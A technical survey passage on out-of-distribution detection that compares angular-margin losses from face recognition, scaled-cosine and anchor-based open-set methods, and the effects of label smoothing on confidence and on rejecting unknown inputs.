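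The HyperTF method has two encoders, one for the signal itself and one for its frequencies, obtained with a Fourier transform. Each produces a unit vector, $z_t$ or $z_f$, and both train with a cosine softmax against the same learned prototypes. An extra loss, $1 - z_t^{\top} z_f$, keeps the two vectors close. There is no separate loss to spread the prototypes.

Lunardi and colleagues tested it on the UCR archive, a large collection of single-channel time-series datasets, and took the unfamiliar signals from other datasets than the known ones. F1 measures how well each method classifies the known signals:

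| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Audio AUROC | Heart recordings AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MSP | 54.5 | 43.4 | 70.0 | 79.0 |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 91.9 | 74.7 | 97.0 | 79.0 |
| SSD+ | 93.8 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 67.5 |
| CIDER | 92.8 | 89.2 | 99.4 | 78.9 |
| HyperTF | 93.9 | 94.6 | 99.5 | 82.5 |

HyperTF beat CIDER in every column, but its second encoder may account for some of that. On near-OOD signals, HyperTF led SSD+ by only 0.1 points. Changing the score on an ordinary cross-entropy network raised AUROC on these signals by 37 points, and replacing cross-entropy with CIDER added less than one more. Training mattered much more on audio, where CIDER improved on the Mahalanobis result by 14.5 points and HyperTF by 19.9.

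## Angular-margin losses from face recognition

Face recognition systems, such as those in phones and passport gates, compare photographs of people who were not in the training set, so the classification layer has no class for them. Engineers therefore discard that layer after training and compare the features. The system judges that two photographs show the same person if the cosine between their features is above a threshold.

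Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017) stated in *SphereFace* that this requires the largest distance between two photographs of one person to be smaller than the smallest distance between photographs of different people. Cross-entropy requires only that the correct training identity get the highest logit. Two photographs of one person can meet that condition while lying at opposite edges of that person's region, each closer to photographs of a neighbouring identity than to the other photograph.

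Angular-margin losses lower the correct class's score during training, so the loss becomes small only when a feature is well inside that class's region. They are still the standard choice for recognising faces and voices, according to *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (Koutsianos, Mosner and colleagues, 2025).

### Where each loss puts its margin

Without the constants, the logit of class $j$ is $\lVert W_j \rVert \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_j$, where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the feature and the class weights. Fixing both lengths at 1 and multiplying by a scale $s$ gives the normalised softmax loss:

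$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos\theta_y}}{e^{s\cos\theta_y} + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace, which Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, introduced, all leave the wrong classes alone and lower the logit of the correct one:

| Loss | Logit of the correct class | Where the margin acts |
|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | $\lVert h \rVert \cos(m\,\theta_y)$ | Multiplies the angle |
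| CosFace | $s\,(\cos\theta_y - m)$ | Subtracts from the cosine |
| ArcFace | $s\cos(\theta_y + m)$ | Adds to the angle |

SphereFace normalises only the class weights, so feature length still sets the scale. Its multiplier also causes a problem, because a cosine rises again after 180 degrees. With $m = 4$, a feature at a right angle to its prototype would get $\cos 360° = 1$, a perfect score. SphereFace therefore replaces the cosine with a piecewise function that keeps falling:

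$$\psi(\theta) = (-1)^k \cos(m\theta) - 2k \quad \text{for } \frac{k\pi}{m} \le \theta \le \frac{(k+1)\pi}{m}$$

At a right angle this gives −3 instead of 1. The steep slope made training unstable, and the original recipe mixed in ordinary cross-entropy to keep it from diverging. Deng and colleagues later computed the angle directly, which allows multipliers that aren't whole numbers, and had no trouble with $m = 1.35$. They also put the three margins into one formula, which takes only a few lines of code:

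```
cosine    = normalise(h) @ normalise(W).T       # one per class
theta     = arccos(clip(cosine[y], -0.9999, 0.9999))
cosine[y] = cos(m1 * theta + m2) - m3           # correct class only
loss      = cross_entropy(s * cosine, y)
```

SphereFace uses `m1`, ArcFace `m2` and CosFace `m3`. Without a margin, `m1` is 1 and the other two are 0. The margin applies only in training.

The three margins behave differently when classes are close together. Take a feature on the arc between two prototypes. The table shows how close it must be to its own prototype before the handicapped logit beats the other one, with the margins that worked best for Deng and colleagues (1.35, 0.35 and 0.5 radians, which is 28.6 degrees):

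| Angle between prototypes | No margin | SphereFace | CosFace | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 45.0° | 38.3° | 30.7° | 30.7° |
| 60° | 30.0° | 25.5° | 9.5° | 15.7° |
| 40° | 20.0° | 17.0° | impossible | 5.7° |

CosFace and ArcFace are equally strict when two class prototypes are 90 degrees apart. As the prototypes get closer, the gap between the two classes narrows under SphereFace, stays at 28.6 degrees under ArcFace, and widens under CosFace. With a margin of 0.35, no feature can satisfy CosFace unless the prototypes are at least 49.5 degrees apart. A margin therefore pushes classes apart as well as tightening them, although none of the three losses has a separate term for dispersion.

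### A feature 60 degrees from its prototype

Suppose a dog image is 60 degrees from the dog prototype and 70 degrees from the cat prototype, with all other prototypes at right angles. The scale is 64, the value used for both CosFace and ArcFace. The cat logit is $64\cos 70° = 21.9$, whichever margin applies to the dog logit:

| Margin | Dog logit | Probability of "dog" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $64 \times 0.5 = 32$ | 99.996% | 0.00004 |
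| CosFace, 0.35 | $64 \times (0.5 - 0.35) = 9.6$ | 5 in a million | 12.3 |
| ArcFace, 0.5 radians | $64\cos(88.6°) \approx 1.5$ | 1 in a billion | 20.4 |

Without a margin, the gradient factor $1 - p_y$ is 0.00004, so training barely moves the image's feature, even though it is only 10 degrees closer to "dog" than to "cat". With either margin, the factor is almost exactly 1. The gradient turns the feature towards the dog prototype and away from the cat prototype, and also moves the two prototypes.

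The loss keeps pulling an image toward its prototype until the image is close enough to offset the margin. *CosFace* and *ArcFace* both report experiments on a face dataset with 10,575 people. If all the wrong prototypes are at right angles to an image in that dataset, the correct person reaches a probability of 99% when the angle between the image and its prototype is 77 degrees without a margin, 55 degrees with CosFace and 49 degrees with ArcFace.

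That may explain why normalisation without a margin did badly on faces. Deng and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on this dataset and tested whether it could match photographs of new people. On pairs with a large age difference, accuracy was 92.3% with ordinary cross-entropy, 88.7% with the normalised softmax and 95.2% with ArcFace. At a scale of 64, the normalised softmax loss is already low when clusters are very loose, and the margin partly compensates for a scale that is too large.

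Tightening the clusters without a margin worked less well. Deng and colleagues trained with the normalised softmax plus a penalty on the angle between each image and its prototype. This reduced the angle between training images and their class mean from 50.5 to 17.5 degrees, but it also reduced the angle between nearest class means from 59.2 to 24.1 degrees. Accuracy on the same test was 90.9%, still lower than with ordinary cross-entropy.

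### Choosing the scale and margin

Scale and margin partly do the same job. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *AdaCos*, plotted the correct class's probability against the angle and found that a smaller scale or a larger margin both keep the loss high at small angles. They concluded that one setting is enough, dropped the margin, and chose the scale so that the probability changes fastest around 45 degrees. The wrong classes stay near right angles during training and contribute about $C - 1$ to the softmax denominator, so the probability is one half at 45 degrees when

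$$s = \sqrt{2}\,\log(C - 1)$$

| Classes | AdaCos scale | Probability exactly on the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 71% |
| 100 | 6.5 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 9.8 | 95% |
| 10,575 | 13.1 | 98% |

The full AdaCos loss starts from this value and recomputes the scale at every step. As the typical angle falls below 45 degrees, the scale falls too, so the loss keeps tightening the classes. On three face benchmarks, it beat the margin losses, which used hand-tuned settings.

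A scale of 64 is a poor default for a ten-class image classifier. It is about twenty times the AdaCos value for ten classes, and nearly five times the value even for 10,575 people.

The clearest sign of too large a margin is that training stalls. In *CosFace*, accuracy rose with the margin up to 0.35 and then levelled off, and above 0.45 the network failed to converge. ArcFace was less sensitive within the range tested, with margins from 0.4 to 0.55 giving accuracies within about 0.25 points of each other. Vision transformers are harder to train with these losses than convolutional networks are. *LVFace* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by training in stages, first comparing each face with only a tenth of the wrong identities, then adding the rest once the class centres had settled.

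Very low probabilities for well-placed images are another symptom of too large a margin. With 2,000 classes, a scale of 30 and an ArcFace margin of 0.5, an image 30 degrees from its prototype gets a probability of 99.97%. With a margin of 1.0, the same image gets 0.2%, and nearly every image has a large loss even if it is well placed. Logging the probability of the correct class with and without the margin helps to detect this. If the probability is high without the margin but stays near zero with it, the margin is probably too large for that scale.

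A network can also train smoothly and end up less accurate. Cevikalp, Uzun and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Compact Polyhedral Conic Classifier for Open and Closed Set Recognition*, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with each loss and measured its accuracy on known classes:

| Loss | CIFAR-100 | FaceScrub (530 celebrities) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| SphereFace | 75.2 | 97.5 |
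| CosFace | 78.9 | 98.0 |
| ArcFace | 77.7 | 97.7 |

All three margin losses improved results on faces but lowered them by 3 to 7 points on CIFAR-100. Their results on the object photographs of PASCAL VOC were so poor that the paper omits them. Cevikalp and colleagues argue that comparing angles works for faces but not for general object categories. This seems too strong, since CIDER also compares only angles and matched cross-entropy's accuracy on CIFAR-100. The poor results are at least as likely to come from settings that suit thousands of similar faces but not a hundred varied classes.

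One option for a network that is hard to train is to add the margin late in training. Koutsianos and colleagues report that engineers in speaker recognition commonly train with a moderate margin and then fine-tune with a much higher one. Other recent methods vary the margin by image quality or class difficulty.

### Matching strangers and rejecting them

Adding a margin to the loss improves face matching. *CosFace* compared networks with the same 64-layer design and training data on finding a person's photograph among a million others. The network trained with cross-entropy ranked the right photograph first 54.9% of the time, and the one trained with the CosFace loss did so 77.1% of the time.

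This is not evidence that margins help to reject unknown classes. Face-recognition researchers also call their task "open-set", but they mean that the people in the test are new, not that the system must detect that they are new. Suppose Anna and Ben are in the training set, and Carla and David are not. If every photograph of Carla lands on Anna's prototype and every photograph of David lands on Ben's, the system tells Carla and David apart perfectly but accepts both as known people. If all their photographs land on one spot far from every prototype, the system rejects both perfectly but cannot tell them apart.

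Deng and colleagues' measurements on people not in the training set show the same limitation. Replacing the normalised softmax with ArcFace brought photographs of these new people closer to each person's own average, from 34.0 to 28.1 degrees, and left the nearest other new person about 66 degrees away. Rejection depends on the angle between a new person and the nearest training identity, which these measurements don't include.

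The training sets also differ. To separate 10,575 people, a network has to encode many fine details of faces, and some of those details will also distinguish people it was not trained on. Separating the ten CIFAR-10 classes requires much less detail, so the network may well place an image of a fox in the dog cluster even when trained with a large margin.

### Scaled cosines for OOD images

A fair test of whether margins improve rejection would train one network with cross-entropy and another with a margin, then score both the same way on unknown classes. Most studies that borrow from face recognition to reject unknowns either leave out the margin or also change something else.

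Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, left it out. They replaced the last layer of two standard networks with a normalised softmax and let each network predict the scale for every image:

$$s = \exp\{\text{BN}(w_s^{\top} h + b_s)\}$$

where BN is batch normalisation, which standardises values within a batch. The detector ignores the scale and scores an image by its largest cosine to any class. It has no settings to tune on unfamiliar images, unlike ODIN and the version of the Mahalanobis detector that it competed against.

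With CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the known datasets, Techapanurak and colleagues ran two kinds of test. When the rival methods could tune their settings on samples of the same OOD set they would face, the cosine method did at least comparably well. When the rivals had to tune on one OOD set and face others, it beat them by a large margin, and it also beat MSP on an ordinary cross-entropy network. (They also found that widely used cropped versions of two OOD sets had a black frame two pixels wide around every image, which makes detection easier, and removed it for their main results.)

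Accuracy on known classes fell somewhat. For a Wide ResNet, it dropped from 96.0% to 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.0% to 78.5% on CIFAR-100. If this matters, they suggest also running an ordinary network for classification, which doubles the computation.

Techapanurak and colleagues depart from face-recognition practice in two ways. They omit the extra layer that face networks usually add to get around the 90-degree limit on a standard ResNet's features, which they found did not improve detection. They also got better results without weight decay on the last layer.

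### Class Anchor Clustering and open-set plankton

Class Anchor Clustering (CAC) uses distances instead of angles. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020), in *Class Anchor Clustering*, proposed it because earlier open-set classifiers measured distances between logit vectors, although cross-entropy does not guarantee that known classes form clusters there. CAC gives each of the $C$ classes a fixed anchor on its own coordinate axis, $c_j = \alpha e_j$. With $d_j$ as the distance from an image's logit vector to anchor $j$, the loss is

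$$L_{\text{CAC}} = \log\left(\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{d_y - d_j}\right) + \lambda\, d_y$$

The first term of the CAC loss is cross-entropy with negative distances as logits. It depends only on differences between distances, so it can be low even when an image's logit vector is far from every anchor. The second term pulls the logit vector towards the anchor of its own class. The anchors form a simplex ETF once their mean is subtracted, but the logit vectors can have any length, so CAC does not constrain them to a hypersphere.

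After training, each centre moves to the mean of its class's correctly classified images. The rejection score for class $j$ is $d_j\,(1 - \text{softmin}(d)_j)$, where softmin is the softmax of the negative distances. The detector rejects an image if its lowest score is above a threshold. With 12 classes and $\alpha = 10$, an image at a distance of 2 from its own centre and about 14 from the others scores nearly zero. An image equally far from all 12 centres is at least 9.6 from each and scores at least 8.8.

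Miller and colleagues report the best results among distance-based open-set classifiers on six benchmarks, including a 15.2% increase in AUROC on Tiny ImageNet. Fixed anchors did better than learned centres, especially with many classes. This agrees with Zou and colleagues' gains from fixing prototypes in advance, but not with the CASE experiments.

*Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues, 2025) compared CAC with ArcFace on microscope images from the Baltic Sea. The automatic cameras also photograph bubbles, fish eggs and species missing from the training set. The zooplankton dataset has 24,123 images in 20 classes, and the phytoplankton dataset has 63,074 in 50. In each of five rounds, the researchers trained on 12 zooplankton or 40 phytoplankton classes and treated others as unknown.

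The ArcFace detector compares a new image with 100 stored images per class and rejects it if no cosine is high enough. The third method, OpenMax, models how far correctly classified images stray from their class's average logits, and moves probability to an extra "unknown" class when an image strays too far. All results here use a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and one threshold for all classes:

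| Dataset and method | Accuracy on known classes, no rejection | Unknown images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Zooplankton, OpenMax | 97.2 | 64.8 ± 18.6 |
| Zooplankton, ArcFace | 98.7 | 72.4 ± 19.4 |
| Zooplankton, CAC | 99.4 | 75.9 ± 18.3 |
| Phytoplankton, OpenMax | 97.0 | 71.6 ± 7.2 |
| Phytoplankton, ArcFace | 98.2 | 73.7 ± 10.2 |
| Phytoplankton, CAC | 98.6 | 72.9 ± 8.1 |

Even the better methods failed to reject about a quarter of the unknown images. Rejection rates also varied much more between rounds than between methods, largely because the unknown species changed from round to round. With a separate threshold for each class, ArcFace rejected 80.1% of unknown phytoplankton and CAC 70.2%, but for zooplankton ArcFace rejected 64.4% and CAC 73.5%. Kareinen and colleagues chose these thresholds using validation images that included unknown classes, so a monitoring station without such images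 can expect somewhat worse results.

The study does not include a plain cross-entropy network scored by MSP or the maximum logit. OpenMax is the nearest substitute, but it uses a different score, and the ArcFace network was also trained with a different optimiser. ArcFace's lead over OpenMax is therefore only weak evidence that the angular margin improves novelty detection.

Its ArcFace settings are unusual, with a scale of 2.39 and a margin of 0.95 radians. If the wrong prototypes are at right angles to the correct one, an image embedded exactly on its own prototype gets a training probability of only 27% with 12 classes and 9% with 40. Accuracy on known classes was still above 98%, even though the margin is far too large by the usual warning signs. A small scale limits the harm from a large margin because it keeps the differences between logits small.

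### Anomalous machine sounds

The most careful attempt to explain why these losses help detection comes from audio. Wilkinghoff and Kurth (2023), in *Why do Angular Margin Losses work well for Semi-Supervised Anomalous Sound Detection?*, studied ten-second recordings of fans, gearboxes, valves and other machines in factory noise. The detector must identify faulty machines after training only on healthy ones. Their network learns to sort recordings into 342 classes based on machine type, section and operating conditions. It then scores a new recording by its cosine distance to the nearest healthy examples.

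Their theorem rewrites the gradient of AdaCos with squared distances in place of cosines. For a feature $z$ with class centres $c_k$ and softmax probabilities $p_k$,

$$\nabla L = \frac{s}{2} \sum_{k \ne y} p_k \left(\nabla \lVert z - c_y \rVert^2 - \nabla \lVert z - c_k \rVert^2\right)$$

Each training step pulls the feature towards its own class centre and pushes it away from the others, most strongly from those with high predicted probability. The loss therefore makes classes compact without a second loss to balance against it. Despite the paper's title, its theorem and experiments concern the cosine softmax. The derivation doesn't need a margin, and the AdaCos loss used in the experiments has none.

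They compared it with a compactness loss, which only pulls recordings towards a fixed random centre for their class. These are AUROCs on the two halves of a 2022 benchmark, averaged over five runs:

| Loss | Classes | Development set | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | 1 | 55.1 | 50.9 |
| Compactness | 7 | 65.0 | 59.3 |
| Compactness | 42 | 76.4 | 66.3 |
| Compactness | 342 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
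| Compactness and cross-entropy | 342 | 79.0 | 71.9 |
| AdaCos | 342 | 79.2 | 73.2 |
| AdaCos, 16 centres per class | 342 | 81.4 | 73.4 |

Dividing the same recordings into more classes raised AUROC by 20 points or more. Replacing the compactness loss with AdaCos added only 1 to 2 points, and AdaCos was just 0.2 and 1.3 points ahead of compactness combined with cross-entropy. On the evaluation half of the 2023 benchmark, the two were nearly equal, with 67.2% for the combination and 67.0% for AdaCos. No network was trained with cross-entropy alone, so these results don't show how much adding compactness to cross-entropy helps.

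Wilkinghoff and Kurth attribute the effect of the labels to the network learning to ignore background noise. With one class, every sound in a recording matters equally, including forklifts and voices. To tell 342 classes apart, the network has to pick out details of each machine, and background noise that all classes share drops out of the features because it doesn't help. Maps of which parts of a recording affected the score fit this explanation. For a gearbox, the network trained with many classes responded to the machine's own frequency bands, while the one-class network did not.

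The explanation assumes that faults change the same sounds that distinguish one machine from another. If a fault changed only what all the classes have in common, the network would have learned to ignore it.

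## Why label smoothing tightens classes but weakens detection

Label smoothing is a small change to the training labels that engineers use because it usually raises accuracy a little. As a side effect, it tightens classes, which CIDER, PALM and the angular-margin losses do by design. It also makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, which is evidence against the belief that tighter classes make detection easier.

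With ordinary labels, the target probability is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing takes a share $\alpha$ of that probability and divides it evenly among all $C$ classes. If $y$ is the correct class, the target for class $k$ and the loss are

$$s_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{\alpha}{C}, \qquad L_{\text{LS}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{C} s_k \log p_k$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, a common choice, the targets for a dog image are 91% for "dog" and 1% for each of the other nine classes.

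### A finite target for the logits

The smoothed loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the targets. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so this fixes how far the correct logit should be above each of the others:

$$f_y - f_k = \log\frac{s_y}{s_k} = \log\left(1 + \frac{C(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\right)$$

The target gap is $\log 91$, or about 4.5, for ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$. It rises to 6.8 for a hundred classes and 9.1 for a thousand, and falls with stronger smoothing. Ordinary cross-entropy has no such target, because a wider gap always lowers the loss. If a dog image has a gap of 10, cross-entropy still widens it slightly, while label smoothing narrows it.

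Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, studied linear classifiers trained with convex penalties on the logits, such as label smoothing. Such a penalty gives every training example a finite best logit vector, and the best vectors for the different classes form the corners of a simplex. A linear classifier usually can't place every example exactly on its corner, so training makes the clusters around the corners as tight as the data allow. For two classes with Gaussian data, Beck et al. proved that the best weights point along Fisher's linear discriminant, the direction in which the logits vary least relative to their mean.

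In the experiments, the direction of the weights changed abruptly once the smoothing strength $\alpha$ rose above zero, then stayed nearly the same as $\alpha$ grew, while their length kept changing. So $\alpha$ affected the scale of the logits much more than accuracy. The theory assumes fixed features, so it doesn't cover a deep network that learns its features at the same time as these weights.

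Deep networks do show the same clustering. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, projected the features of three classes at a time onto a plane through the classes' weight vectors. With ordinary labels the classes formed broad clusters, and with smoothing they formed tight ones. The squared distance from a feature $h$ to the weights of class $k$ shows why:

$$\lVert h - w_k \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 - 2\,w_k^{\top}h + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

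If the class weights have similar lengths and the constants $b$ are small, equal logits mean equal distances from the class weights. Label smoothing gives all the wrong classes the same target, so it draws a dog image towards the "dog" weights and to the same distance from the "cat" weights as from the "truck" weights. This erases the information in an ordinary network's wrong-class logits that one dog looks rather like a cat and another like a horse. Müller and colleagues found that networks trained with label smoothing made worse teachers for other networks, which learn partly from those similarities.

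*MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the tightening in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On validation images, smoothing reduced the average distance within classes from 0.331 to 0.254 and raised a measure of separation between classes from 0.445 to 0.461. Harun and colleagues likewise describe label smoothing as strengthening neural collapse. By the usual geometric measures, a smoothed network should therefore be better at detecting novel inputs.

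### Lee and Cheon's detection experiments

In *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Cheon (2020) trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with different smoothing strengths $\alpha$, and measured each network's AUROC on five OOD sets. Label smoothing worsened detection at every strength they tried, and stronger smoothing worsened it more.

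They also recorded the expected calibration error, which measures how far a network's probabilities are from its accuracy. At the value of $\alpha$ that minimised this error, accuracy was always higher than without smoothing, but detection was still worse. Above that value, AUROC dropped sharply for the networks trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10. An engineer who chose $\alpha$ by accuracy or calibration would not have noticed that detection had got worse.

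Lee and Cheon don't name their detection score. They followed the published code for outlier exposure, which uses MSP by default, so their results are probably evidence about MSP only.

They offer two explanations. One compares smoothing with outlier exposure, a method that trains a detector on real examples of unfamiliar images. Outlier exposure adds a term to the loss that pushes the network towards equal probabilities for all classes on those images. Label smoothing contains the same term:

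$$L_{\text{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,H(q, p) + \alpha\,H(u, p)$$

where $H$ is cross-entropy, $q$ the ordinary label and $u$ the uniform distribution. But here the term acts on the known images. In effect, smoothing trains the network to treat its own classes a little like outliers. This accounts for the lower confidence on known images, but AUROC falls only if the confidence on unfamiliar images doesn't drop to match, and the comparison doesn't explain why it wouldn't.

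Lee and Cheon's other explanation comes from knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns from the probabilities that a teacher network assigns. Label smoothing is equivalent to distillation from a teacher that assigns every class the same probability, whatever the image. Such a teacher can't distinguish known images from unfamiliar ones, and Lee and Cheon suggest that a student inherits its teacher's ability to do so.

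In tests with real teachers, students had about the same AUROC as their teachers, even when outlier exposure had improved the teacher and the student was trained only on known images. With a teacher fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet outliers, AUROC on SVHN was 94.2% for the teacher and 94.5% for the student. On handwritten digits, it was 84.3% for the teacher and 91.0% for the student. A student with a different architecture and half as many parameters did about as well.

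These experiments show that softening the labels does no harm in itself. A teacher's probabilities also take some weight from the correct class, but they distribute it according to which classes the image resembles. Label smoothing seems to weaken detection because it distributes that weight evenly.

### What smoothing adds to the gradient

A more detailed explanation starts from how smoothing changes each training step. Zhou and colleagues show that the smoothed loss is ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on the correct logit:

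$$L_{\text{LS}} = -\log p_y + \alpha\left(f_y - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} f_k\right)$$

Differentiating the penalty gives what smoothing adds to the gradient of logit $k$:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbf{1}[k=y] - \frac{1}{C}\right)$$

*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) examines how label smoothing affects the largest logit, which mostly determines the network's confidence. If the prediction is right, the largest logit belongs to the correct class. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes, smoothing then adds $0.1 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.09$ to the gradient of the loss with respect to that logit. If the prediction is wrong, it adds $0.1 \times (0 - 0.1) = -0.01$. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so smoothing pushes the largest logit down when the network is right and very slightly up when it is wrong.

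Suppose the network gives its predicted class a probability of 80%. These are the gradients of the largest logit:

| Prediction | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −0.20 | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Wrong | +0.80 | +0.79 | −0.01 |

Both losses raise the largest logit when the prediction is right and lower it when the prediction is wrong. Label smoothing weakens the upward push by almost half but leaves the downward push nearly unchanged.

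Some images are ambiguous, so Xia and colleagues also replace the one-hot label with the true probability that the prediction is correct. Smoothing then adds 0.08 to the gradient on the predicted class's logit if that probability is 90%, and 0.04 if it is 50%. Among images on which the network is equally confident, smoothing therefore pushes this logit down most for the images the network is most likely to have right.

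Smoothing shrinks all the probabilities but keeps their order. For example, a true probability of 90% becomes a target of 82%, and one of 60% becomes 55%. A network that matched its targets perfectly would therefore rank images exactly as it would without smoothing. Xia and colleagues accept this but argue that no network fits all its data equally well. The order changes when the network is confident about an image that it has fitted badly.

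For example, suppose a cross-entropy network labels one dog image correctly, with a logit gap of 10 over every other class, and labels another dog "cat" with a gap of 5. The MSP is 99.96% for the correct prediction and 94.3% for the wrong one. If smoothing reduces the correct prediction's gap to the target of 4.5 but leaves the wrong one's at 5, the correct prediction's MSP falls to 91%, below that of the wrong one.

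Logits measured in real networks fit this account. Xia and colleagues compared test images with the same MSP and found that, after smoothing, the largest logit tended to be higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, while after ordinary training it was about the same for both.

Zhou and colleagues describe a related effect, which they call error amplification. When the network is wrong, the penalty pushes down the correct class's logit, which is already too low, and so increases the wrong class's lead. With a small vision transformer on ImageNet, smoothing raised accuracy from 74.2% to 75.9%. Accuracy was 73.6% with only the error-amplifying part of the penalty, and 76.0% with only that part removed. Error amplification therefore reduces the accuracy of ordinary smoothing very little, though it may still affect confidence.

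### Rejecting mistakes on ImageNet and Cityscapes

Xia and colleagues tested their explanation on selective classification, where a network gives no answer when its confidence is low. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network on Cityscapes to label every pixel of a street scene. Only the smoothing strength varied between runs of the same network. They left out techniques that mix training labels because those would have confounded the comparison.

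Label smoothing usually lowered the error rate slightly when networks had to classify every input. When they could reject inputs, the smoothed networks soon did worse than the ordinary ones, and stronger smoothing widened the gap. To keep the error rate among accepted ImageNet images at or below 1%, the smoothed networks had to reject almost every image. In one street scene, both kinds of network labelled part of the sidewalk as road, but the ordinary network was unsure about those pixels while the smoothed one was highly confident.

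The effect was stronger on images unlike the training data. Xia and colleagues combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same thousand classes and kept the tenth of all images on which the ResNet-50 was most confident:

| Training | Photographs accepted | Of these, wrong | Sketches accepted | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7,940 | 94 | 1,148 | 74 |
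| Smoothing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 7,422 | 174 | 1,666 | 296 |
| Smoothing, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 6,808 | 225 | 2,280 | 549 |
| Smoothing, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 6,726 | 258 | 2,362 | 647 |

Overall, 1.8% of the accepted images were wrong with cross-entropy, 5.2% with the mildest smoothing and 10.0% with the strongest. The number of accepted sketches also doubled. More than half of the additional sketches had the right label, so some of that increase is harmless, but with $\alpha = 0.1$ the number of confidently mislabelled sketches quadrupled.

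These results may also explain why earlier large surveys of published ImageNet networks found that some very accurate ones were surprisingly bad at rejecting their own mistakes. Xia and colleagues checked the training recipes and found that many of those networks had used label smoothing, which is so common on ImageNet that papers don't always mention it.

### Repairing the ranking with logit normalisation

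The damage is partly reversible without retraining. Cattelan and Silva (2024), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, had found that normalising the logits at test time helps many pretrained networks, though not all. The method subtracts the average logit, divides by the length of the resulting vector and uses the largest entry as the score:

$$S_{\text{norm}}(x) = \frac{\max_k \bar f_k}{\left(\sum_{k} |\bar f_k|^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}}, \qquad \bar f_k = f_k - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} f_j$$

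The power $p$ comes from a search on known validation images. LogitNorm also divides logits by their length, but in the training loss, while this method changes only the score.

Suppose a ten-class network gives one image logits of 6 and 2 for its top two classes and gives a second image 8 and 4, with all remaining logits zero. The top class leads by 4 in both cases, and MSP ranks the second image higher, at 97.9% compared with 96.3%. With $p = 5$, the normalised score ranks the second image lower, at 0.997 compared with 0.9997, because its runner-up is proportionally closer to the top. This is the correction a smoothed network needs, because a larger top logit at similar confidence is a sign of a mistake there.

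In Xia and colleagues' experiments, normalisation recovered most of what smoothing had lost and kept the gain in accuracy. It made almost no difference to the cross-entropy networks, because their largest logit contains little extra information about mistakes once MSP is known.

### From mistakes to unknown classes

All of this concerns images from known classes that the network mislabels. A network trained on CIFAR-10, by contrast, has no correct label for a fox. Training includes no foxes, so smoothing changes their logits only through the weights that also process dogs and cats. Detection gets worse if smoothing lowers the logits of well-recognised dogs more than those of foxes, but the ranking doesn't change if it lowers both equally. Xia and colleagues leave the effect of smoothing on OOD detection to future work, and we can't tell from their gradients which happens.

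Lee and Cheon's experiments are direct evidence that label smoothing harms detection with softmax scores, assuming they used maximum softmax probability (MSP). The sketch results also suggest harm, although the sketches show known classes in an unfamiliar style.

The finite target may also weaken **logit scores**. The maximum logit and the energy score rely on known images having larger logits, but smoothing keeps the correct logit at a nearly fixed height above the others. Suppose a smoothed ten-class network has a target gap of 4.5 and a fox happens to get a gap of 6. That gap is unusual for the network, yet the fox's MSP is 97.8%, compared with 91% for a dog exactly on target. The logit scores would probably rank the fox above the dog too. Xia and colleagues found that smoothing severely weakened the energy score, but they again tested it on misclassified known images. The practical evidence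 is also mixed, since some strong open-set baselines combine label smoothing with the maximum logit.

The evidence on **distance scores** is less direct. Tighter known classes should help a nearest-neighbour detector if the features of unfamiliar inputs don't move. But smoothing also removes information from the features. Zhou and colleagues froze ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with and without smoothing, then fitted a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 to each network's features. Accuracy was 74.6% with smoothing and 81.4% without. Features that are worse at separating unfamiliar classes from each other may also be worse at separating them from known classes, though the experiment doesn't test that.

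Their own method, MaxSup, penalises the largest logit instead of the correct one:

$$L_{\text{MaxSup}} = -\log p_y + \alpha\left(\max_k f_k - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} f_k\right)$$

MaxSup and label smoothing apply the same penalty when a prediction is correct. When it is wrong, MaxSup lowers the score of the wrongly predicted class, not the correct one. MaxSup kept more of the variation within classes than smoothing did (0.300 compared with 0.254 on validation images), and accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered to 81.0%. The ResNet-50 reached 77.7% accuracy on ImageNet with MaxSup, 76.9% with smoothing and 76.4% with neither.

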